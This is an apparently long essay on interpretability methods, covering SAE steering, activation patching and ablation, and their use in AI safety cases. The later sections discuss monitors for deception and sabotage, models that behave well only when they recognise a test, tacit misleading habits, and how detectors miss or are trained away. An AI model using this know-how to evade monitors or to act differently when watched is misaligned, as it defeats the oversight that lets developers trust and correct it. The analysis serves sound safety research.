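To steer with a latent, Templeton and colleagues clamped it, which means fixing it at a chosen value. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?*, this method changes one entry of the sparse code, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen latent cancels out. If x is the activation, w the latent's direction, z its current value and α the chosen value, the new activation is

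x′ = x + (α − z)w

At high strengths, the latent's own pattern of firing hardly matters. Suppose its usual maximum is 5 and α is 50. The intervention adds 50w where the latent was silent and 45w where it was firing at that maximum. Steering like this therefore tests the direction but gives almost no evidence about when the latent fires, which is what most labels describe.

Clamping a latent to ten times its usual maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* presented the altered model, whose replies kept turning to the bridge whatever the subject, to the public.

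Text would not normally take the network so far along that direction, so later layers may respond in ways they otherwise never would. Suppose w has a similarity of 0.1 with an unrelated direction for opera, and a later neuron fires only when the strength along the opera direction exceeds 2. At its usual maximum of 5, the latent adds 0.5 to that strength, which is not enough on its own to make the neuron fire. Clamped at 50, the latent adds 5, and the neuron fires.

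Interference of this kind probably doesn't explain the Golden Gate result, since it would more likely have produced a jumble of topics than one particular bridge. The experiment is good evidence that later layers connect this direction with the bridge, but poor evidence about what the latent does at ordinary strengths. To check the label, Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model grade about 1,000 passages on which the latent fired, and all the strong activations fitted the label. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the median activation did not fit it.

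Several controls would help establish the latent's ordinary role. Adding random directions of the same length shows how much of the effect any push that large would cause. Judging by the causal editing scores of partly random SAEs, this can be a good deal. Raising the strength in small steps shows whether the effect begins within the latent's normal range. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened a tennis latent, for instance, the model first named soccer. Researchers can also set a latent to zero on text where it normally fires. This keeps the latent within its range, although a zero may be unusual alongside the rest of the activation. They can also test unrelated abilities, because a model that has become worse at everything may only seem to have changed in the intended way.

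### Steering against simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AxBench*, that includes such a check. They took 500 concepts at a time from the published labels of SAE latents for two Gemma 2 models, and tried to make the models bring each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

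They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. They measured the chance that the method gives a higher score to a passage with the concept than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The table shows averages over four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
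| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Supervised probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting steered best by a wide margin, but this isn't evidence against latents being real, because the models' developers trained them to follow instructions and a prompt can affect every layer. The difference between averages is a more relevant comparison because, like SAE steering, it adds a single direction to the activations. With only 144 examples per concept, it steered better than the SAE.

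The table also shows that detecting a concept and producing it are different abilities. The probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAE. Choosing a latent with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. One reason may be that a good detector has to cancel out everything else that varies in the activation, so its direction can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation.

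Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels on their latents, which often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Because the benchmark tests a latent's direction and label together, a latent with a strong and consistent effect can still score zero if its label is wrong.

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to separate the two by replacing the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured how much of each post it fired on and found the tag that best matched this pattern. They kept up to 50 of the best latent-tag pairs from each forum, then steered the larger Gemma model with those latents at two layers. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting.

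This suggests that poor labelling caused many of the original failures. The match with LoRA is weaker evidence, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts and might also have improved with the simpler tags, as prompting did. But the latents nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which is harder to explain by easier tags alone. The method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

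Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage, and their examples support this. When they steered with a latent tagged "alcohol", the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. When they used one tagged "formula-1", it filled the lyrics of a Rick Astley song with pole positions and starting grids. AxBench found that, with every steering method it tested, stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions.

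### A pathway the network never uses

An intervention can also mislead at moderate strengths. In activation patching, researchers run a network on two prompts and copy part of an activation from one run into the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that copying only the activation's value along one direction can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

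Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when the right answer is "John" and −1 when it is "Mary". Later layers read only the second, which is 0 for both prompts. Along the direction (0.71, 0.71), the John prompt has a strength of 0.71 and the Mary prompt has a strength of −0.71. Giving the Mary prompt the John prompt's strength means adding 1.41 along this direction, which changes its activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Later layers now receive a 1 where they had always received 0, and the output may change to "John".

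This result could easily mislead a researcher into thinking that the network stores the name along this direction and reads it from there. The direction combines an entry that carries the name but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but carries no information about the name. Patching either entry alone would not change the output. Copying the whole activation would not change it either, because the result would be (1, 0). Researchers should suspect an artifact when patching a direction has a large effect but patching the whole activation that contains it has none. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 on a task that involves choosing between names.

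Zhengxuan Wu and several colleagues replied in 2024 that the structure in such cases is real, since the pathway exists in the weights. It does exist, but the network doesn't use a pathway that no input ever activates, so such a pathway can't make a direction a feature in the sense at issue here. The risk of finding such directions is greatest with methods that search for whichever direction changes the output most. Ordinary SAEs learn only from activations, so their training doesn't favor these directions, although a strong enough clamp might still activate an unused pathway.

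### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Suppose attention head A normally adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer. Head B adds nothing while A is working but adds 2 points if A's contribution is missing. Removing A then lowers the score by only 1 point, so A seems to contribute only a third of what it normally does. If researchers hold B's output at its normal value while they remove A, the score falls by the full 3 points.

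Real networks do something similar. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rushing and Nanda showing that when attention heads are ablated, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Overlapping latents may raise a related problem. For example, removing one of the five coffee latents in Llama might have little effect if the other four carry enough of the same information.

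Hu and colleagues compare this with an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain area in one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the mouse had to act. Together, the results showed that each hemisphere can restore the other. From the first result alone, the researchers might have concluded that the area hardly mattered. Removing components together can reveal the same kind of backup in a network.

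An ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops normal song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change disrupts other regions that normally receive its signals. Researchers who zero a latent may likewise be measuring how much an unusual activation disrupts later layers, in addition to what the latent contributed.

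### Present, relevant and playing a role

Hu and colleagues separate three claims that interpretability studies often treat as one: that information is present, that it is causally relevant, and that the component carrying it plays a particular role. Information can be present without being relevant. For example, BERT's activations contain information about parts of speech, but its predictions hardly depend on it. An intervention can establish that a component is relevant, but it may not show which role the component plays, because several roles may explain the same effect.

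Joshi and colleagues note that if changing an activation changes how often a model refuses requests, researchers can conclude that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks.

Suppose that removing a certain direction makes a model produce fewer apologetic refusals. The direction might record that a request is dangerous, carry the decision to refuse, or just produce phrases such as "I'm sorry". If it records danger, removing it should also change the model's answer when someone asks whether the request is dangerous. If it carries the decision, that answer should stay the same. If it only produces apologies, the model might still refuse in other words, and strengthening the direction should add apologies to a harmless letter. All three accounts are compatible with the drop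 in apologetic refusals, so labeling the direction requires tests whose expected results differ between them.

### The direction and its label

Successful manipulation can be strong evidence that a network uses a direction. It is most convincing when the effect appears at strengths that occur without intervention, is larger than the effect of random directions, and doesn't depend on a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Even then, Hacking's argument supports believing that something real produces these effects, but not that it has the exact boundaries a dictionary gives it, since the direction halfway between cats and cars also has real effects.

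Steering gives less support to the label, because the label usually describes what makes a latent fire, while steering shows what the latent's direction does. Other evidence is needed to show that the two match. Jørgensen and Hansen provide some. They chose latents mainly by where they fired, and steering still produced the expected topics. Dropping the one part of their procedure that considered effects on the output made little difference. But they kept only the best matches from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, and most of their tags named topics that are easy to recognise in text.

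Even among these latents, a tag could be only roughly right. Steering with the one tagged "spain" led the model to write a code comment in Spanish, and the AxBench judge gave the answer no credit for the concept. The direction clearly affected the output, but that answer alone doesn't show whether it represents the country, the language or something that includes both.

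## What this means for safety cases that rely on detecting a feature

Uncertainty about what a latent represents, such as whether it stands for Spain, Spanish or both, does little harm when someone is only steering a chatbot, but it is serious when a company offers a latent as evidence that its model is safe. Engineers who build systems whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft, often have to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

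Suppose a safety case claims that an AI coding assistant will not secretly sabotage its developer's software, because a latent labelled "deception" never fired in a million coding sessions. This argument assumes that secret sabotage involves deception and that deception always makes the latent fire. Anyone with the logs can check that the latent never fired, but it is much harder to check that deception always makes it fire, because that depends on how the latent relates to the network's own units.

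### An interpretability-based case from 2024

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a well-known example that Anthropic published in 2024, Roger Grosse imagined how a developer could justify deploying a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. (ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of risk.) A central worry is sabotage, in which the model deliberately undermines the tests or monitoring meant to keep it safe. One sketch relies on SAEs or similar tools. Its main claim is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off a monitor that watches its features, which would lead to a close analysis of the session.

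In the sketch, a feature of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active. If one is active more than a handful of times after deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. A feature of medium concern, such as deception, is a problem only in some contexts. The developer would also steer the model to find out whether it behaves differently when it classifies its situation as a test, and would try the tools on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

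Grosse offered the sketches as hypothetical examples and wrote that none of the three fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. He acknowledged, among other weaknesses, that reliable features of high concern are hard to find and that model organisms may not resemble models that go wrong by themselves. The interpretability sketch is still instructive because it uses features in three ways: monitoring them for signs of trouble, changing them to see how behaviour responds, and treating their inactivity as evidence that nothing is wrong. These uses don't all require features to be equally real.

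### Alarms

A latent can work as an alarm without being one of the network's units or having an accurate label. Even the direction halfway between cats and cars would do for a monitor that should flag both. The developer only has to show that the signal usually occurs with the problem in the setting where the monitor will run. Similarly, a smoke detector responds to particles in the air, whether or not they come from a fire. It works in a home because the particles and fire usually occur together there, but it would be useless in a kitchen where something burns every hour.

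A latent used as an alarm therefore has to be judged against other detectors for the same task. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with ordinary probes at recognising harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A probe trained on the full activation was nearly perfect. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A classifier that combined about 20 latents could fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. SAEs adapted to chat data closed about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some useful information.

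The latents detected harmful intent less well than the probe did. This doesn't show that the latents are artifacts, since people chose that category and the network may spread it over several units. But it does make the probe the better choice for an alarm.

Probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of harm. Neurons are one alternative. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an AI agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using the passages that activate them, their descriptions and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

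Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are harmful, and a detector flags 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be right. This may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a more careful, resource-intensive check, which then has to cover about 1% of sessions instead of all of them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, recommends this arrangement in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a 2025 essay written in a personal capacity.

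The 2024 sketch would not work with that many false alarms. If more than a handful of activations would end a deployment of a million sessions, the false alarm rate can be at most a few in a million. Discussing the sketch in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find a feature that fires only when the model is behaving catastrophically. The person who replied agreed that this was an open problem and suggested combining signals. A monitor might respond when a feature for harmful intent is active and features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not. This would prevent many false alarms when novelists use the model, but it would also miss a model that pursued a harmful plan while writing as a character.

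### Suppressing "this is a test"

A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them could pass every test its developer sets. To check for this, the developer can try to find whatever in the network represents "this is a test", suppress it, and run the tests again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

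This use needs more than a correlation. If the suppressed direction represents wariness about suspicious requests in general, suppressing it could make the model help with a fraud that it would otherwise have refused. The researchers would then conclude that the model had behaved well only because it was being tested, when it would have refused a real fraudster too. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the direction only records that a prompt looks artificial, while another part of the network represents the suspicion of being tested and affects the model's decisions, suppressing the direction will change nothing. The researchers will be reassured about a model that is still behaving well only because it suspects a test. Backup components could produce the same false reassurance.

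Researchers can reduce both risks by checking that the intervention worked as intended. After suppression, the model should stop mentioning tests in its written reasoning and should answer that the situation is real when asked. Its behaviour should stay the same on prompts it had not treated as possible tests. Suppressing related directions, such as those for fiction or danger, shows whether the effect is specific to tests.

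Anthropic used SAE latents in this way before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, several latents that became more active late in training represented fake or suspicious content. Suppressing such representations made misbehaviour moderately more common in some tests. This suggests that the original test results were somewhat too favourable, but it doesn't show by how much, because a direction for suspicious content might also help the model to be careful with real users.

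Natural language autoencoders can raise the same concern without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They corroborated those signs with independent methods.

An audit of this kind can succeed with an unreliable tool. If a description suggests a problem that isn't there, further tests can expose the mistake, and the developer loses some time. If the problem is real, the developer has learned something even if the tool misses other problems. For this reason, Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is safe.

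### Arguments from silence

The central claim of the 2024 sketch is that sabotage can't happen without setting off the monitor, so if the monitor isn't triggered, that is evidence of safety. This argument needs a stronger realism about features than the other uses do, because it assumes that the dangerous property has no form in the network besides the one being monitored. A monitor could detect one form of deception very well and still provide no information about other forms.

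The obvious evidence for such a claim is ablation. If a model organism stops sabotaging code when researchers remove a feature, its sabotage depended on that feature. But critics of the sketch pointed out that a different model could sabotage code through another combination of features, or through a mechanism that features describe badly. They also expected the evidence to weaken as models improve, since a more capable model can probably find more ways to do the same harm.

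Splitting is one reason a monitor can miss a property. A small dictionary might have a single latent for deception, while a larger one has separate latents for flattery, bluffing in games, false alibis in crime stories and concealed faults in code. A developer who monitors only the latent with the clearest label may detect only false alibis. Monitoring the whole group is better, but it requires knowing which latents belong to it, and another training run may divide the group differently or include a latent that the first run missed. It is better to monitor a region of the activation space that appears in every run than any one latent.

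Absorption leaves a gap that is easier to overlook, because the broad latent keeps its convincing label. A general deception latent could fire on lies in fiction, business and politics but not on concealed faults in code, because a narrower latent fires there instead. It would score well on tests covering a wide range of lies, but miss the concealed faults that the safety case is about. Measuring strength along the latent's direction may detect some of these missed cases.

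No choice of latent or direction helps if the property is tacit, meaning that the model behaves as if it had the property but doesn't represent it internally. Suppose training slightly rewarded a model for reporting progress, and it learned to skip awkward tests, describe failures mildly and choose the easiest benchmark. Each habit has its own local cause, and together they mislead readers of the reports, but the network may never represent the aim of misleading anyone. A monitor for deceptive intent would then detect nothing, although the harm is the same as if the model had intended to deceive.

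Tacit deception is less plausible when the scheme is long and has to adapt. A model that hides a flaw from several reviewers over many days probably has to keep track of what each of them knows. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the more orderly part of a network, though he says he can't be sure. A safety case could reasonably use feature detection only for long, adaptive schemes and rely on other evidence for misleading habits.

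The features of highest concern are the ones an SAE is least likely to learn. As Goldowsky-Dill points out, dictionary learning generally finds only features that occur in its training data, and a safe model's ordinary activity should contain no intent to cause a catastrophe. Among the latents SAEs do learn, the rarest ones in Pythia-160M were among the least likely to reappear in another training run. To help an SAE learn the features of concern, a developer could add transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere, train the SAE on a version of the model from before safety training, or push the model into behaving badly. Prompting alone can't be enough, since a safe model should refuse to cause a catastrophe even when told to. All these methods work only if the feature takes the same form when the deployed model misbehaves unprompted.

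Examples of lesser faults are easier to collect. Goldowsky-Dill suggests learning a deception feature from harmless cases, such as a model playing a dishonest car salesman, and then testing whether the feature also activates when a model vouches for code with a hidden flaw. Another proposal from the same online debate is to detect all lying. If networks represent their beliefs in a simple way, a detector could compare those beliefs with the model's statements. The proposal assumes that all strategic deception involves lying, but people can also deceive by leaving something out or stating a misleading truth, and so could a model. The proposal also requires the network to represent its beliefs in the same way when it has a reason to hide them.

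Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the most realistic way to make powerful AI reliably safe. In his essay he argues that it won't provide high reliability, at least not for systems far more intelligent than people. By high reliability he means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To be that confident in a model because no dangerous feature was detected, researchers would need to know that they hadn't missed anything, and he doubts that explaining 90% or even 99% of the model would be enough. The tools make errors, nobody has the true answer to check them against, and networks seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and partly learned behaviors.

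One reader answered that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another objected that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of the small part of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda also doubted that an accurate reconstruction amounts to understanding. An SAE's reconstruction could carry information through the exact strengths of its latents, or through latents that don't quite mean what people think. Running the reconstruction instead of the original activations would then preserve the deception researchers meant to leave out.

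Tests that look only at a model's outputs have the same limitation, because failing to detect something doesn't show that it is absent. Shone and Dunlap studied models trained to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, a process called "unlearning". Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model that no longer answers dangerous questions may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them. For the same reason, Nanda argues that critics shouldn't hold interpretability and output tests to different standards of certainty. He recommends combining many imperfect safeguards, including interpretability, which is useful if its errors differ from those of the others.

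### How much silence is worth

An invented example shows how much it matters whether a detector covers the whole property or only part of it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is disposed to deceive its overseers, and a detector for that disposition never fires during a long series of tests. If the model has no such disposition, the chance of this result is 99%. If it does, the chance is 5% when the detector covers the whole disposition and 70% when it covers only a fragment.

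Let M mean that the model has the disposition, S that the detector stays silent, and c the developer's confidence that it tracks the whole kind. Then

P(S | M) = 0.05c + 0.7(1 − c)

and, by Bayes' theorem,

P(M | S) = 0.05 × P(S | M) / (0.05 × P(S | M) + 0.95 × 0.99)

With 90% confidence, P(S | M) is 0.045 + 0.07 = 0.115. The remaining risk is 0.00575 / (0.00575 + 0.9405), or about 0.6%.

| Confidence that the detector tracks the whole kind | Chance of silence despite the disposition | Remaining risk |
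|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 0.115 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 0.505 | 2.6% |
| 0% | 0.7 | 3.6% |

If the detector doesn't fire, the estimated risk falls to about an eighth of its previous level with 90% confidence in the feature, but only to about half with 30% confidence, even though the detector, threshold and log are the same.

Making the detector more sensitive to the cases it already covers would reduce the risk only partly. Even if it never missed anything when it tracked the whole kind, and we were 90% confident that it did track the whole kind, the remaining risk would be about 0.4%, all of it from the possibility that the detector tracks only a fragment. Running the same tests for longer wouldn't remove that possibility either, because the detector would miss a form of deception outside the fragment every time.

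A second detector with the same error rates could help much more. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the risk falls from 0.6% to about 0.07% when neither detector fires. But suppose researchers built both detectors from the same examples of deception, so that if one covers only a fragment, the other covers the same fragment. The risk then falls only to about 0.4%. A latent and a probe may well have this problem if researchers used the same examples to choose the latent and train the probe.

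The least certain number in this calculation is c, the confidence that the detector tracks the whole kind. A developer can count false alarms, but estimating c requires a judgment about how the network is organised. The evidence for it includes whether the detector's signal survives a change of seed or method, whether it holds in unfamiliar text, and whether the detector catches forms of the behaviour that nobody used to build it.

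### What recent safety cases rely on

In 2025, Anthropic moved from sketches of safety cases to a case about real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a catastrophe. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The report described nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Working on a real deployment also exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

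Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader argument than the interpretability sketch. One of its main claims is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. Four claims support this one, covering experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment. Other claims address what the models could do covertly and whether safeguards would limit the damage. A failure to detect something inside the network would therefore weaken the case without destroying it. The report lists several limitations, including that awareness of evaluations may be more common than Anthropic believes.

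METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's misalignment section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

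An argument that a model's capabilities are too limited to cause serious harm doesn't depend on detecting any feature. But that argument weakens as models improve, so safety cases must rely more on evidence about what a model is disposed to do. This evidence is getting harder to obtain from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. That level of reliability is reasonable for an alarm backed by other safeguards, but it is well below what a safety case would need to infer that something is absent because the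 monitors didn't detect it.

### Can validation replace realism?

One could argue that developers don't need to know whether a feature is real. They can train model organisms with known hidden behaviours, check whether the detector finds those behaviours, and rely on the measured success rate. Engineers validate many instruments this way without settling philosophical questions about what they measure.

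For an alarm, this is largely right, as long as the organisms resemble the cases the alarm will be used on. But a detector with a perfect test record can still have a substantial miss rate. One that misses 14% of a population of organisms would still catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% by the same standard would require catching 59 in a row.

How researchers made the organisms matters as much as how many there are. In the invented example, suppose a detector that tracks the whole kind catches each organism with probability 0.95, and one that tracks only a fragment catches an organism with probability 0.3. The developer starts with 30% confidence that the detector tracks the whole kind, and the detector then catches all five organisms. If researchers made each organism in an unrelated way, confidence rises to over 99%, and the risk that remains when the detector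 doesn't fire falls from 2.6% to 0.3%. If they made all five the same way, a fragment that covers one organism covers them all, so confidence rises only to about 53% and the risk falls only to 1.9%.

Even a varied collection leaves open whether a model that becomes deceptive without anyone intending it represents deception internally in the same way as models that researchers made deceptive on purpose. This is Goodman's problem again. Every success so far fits both "the detector finds deception" and "the detector finds deception that researchers have trained into a model". The two differ only when deception arises unintentionally, which is the case the developer cares about, so testing more organisms of the same general sort can't separate them.

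Moderate realism can supply the missing reason. If a network has one unit that takes part in deception, and different kinds of training make use of it, a detector for that unit should also work on new cases. Shone and Dunlap found some support for this in models that researchers had finetuned, or trained further, to have hidden behaviours. The behaviours reused functions that neurons had before finetuning, and comparing each neuron with its earlier version helped an auditor find them. If natural misalignment also builds on existing functions, model organisms are a better guide to it than if each training process produced its own mechanism. However, the auditor could compare the model with an earlier version, which a monitor working on a single activation may not be able to do.

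Validation is therefore better seen as a test of the realist assumption than as a substitute for it. A participant in the online debate about the 2024 sketch set two conditions for trusting a feature. It should be necessary for the misbehaviour in every organism in a diverse, realistic set, and researchers should have found it with very little searching among those same cases. The second condition matters because some of a hundred thousand latents will fit any small set of organisms by luck. If both conditions held, this person would be over 80% confident that the monitor would catch a given attempt at sabotage, enough to cut the risk by a factor of more than five. But they doubted that anyone would find such a feature, and they worried about false alarms. They also mentioned that organisms might coordinate to spoil the test by sending all their attempts through one feature.

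Goldowsky-Dill thinks it is feasible to build model organisms with poisoned training data, but hard to build convincing examples of deliberate scheming. Another option is to catch the first model that schemes in earnest and study it, which he calls a risky game. That risk gives developers a reason to limit what a model could do before they know whether their detectors work.

### What a feature-based claim should state

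Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify. "Our deception feature did not fire" would be a good example of the problem, because it leaves out which model and detector were used, how strong a signal had to be to count, and what forms of deception the detector has been able to find.

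To make a useful claim about detecting a feature, a developer would specify the exact model version, layer and threshold. They would also state whether the monitor detects when a latent fires or measures the activation's strength along a direction, since absorption affects the two differently. Finally, they would explain what they are using the signal for, because each use requires different evidence.

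| Use | What the developer should claim | What the developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The signal catches a stated share of a stated behaviour in this setting | Catch and false alarm rates on current traffic and on deliberate attempts at evasion, next to those of an ordinary probe |
| Intervention | Suppressing the direction removes the model's suspicion of a test and changes little else | Other signs of suspicion disappear, and random or related directions don't have the same effect on behaviour |
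| Argument from silence | The dangerous property rarely occurs without the signal, whatever form it takes | Success on organisms made in ways that played no part in choosing the detector, agreement with a method that has different errors, and the remaining risk if the detector covers only a fragment |

A developer who can't support the claim in the last row can still make a narrower one. Suppose researchers made 50 model organisms that concealed flaws in code, using methods the detector hadn't been exposed to. Suppose also that the detector caught 45 of them, then flagged nothing during a month of internal coding work. The developer could claim that concealment of the tested kinds probably wasn't common that month. This claim doesn't cover other kinds of deception or the model's goals, but another team could repeat the test and might get a different result.

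Such a claim can also become outdated with further training, which can separate the parts of a network that write a signal from the parts that read it. Training against a detector can also teach a model to keep the dangerous property while losing the signal. After any substantial training, the developer should therefore test the detector again before treating a lack of detections as evidence that the property is absent.
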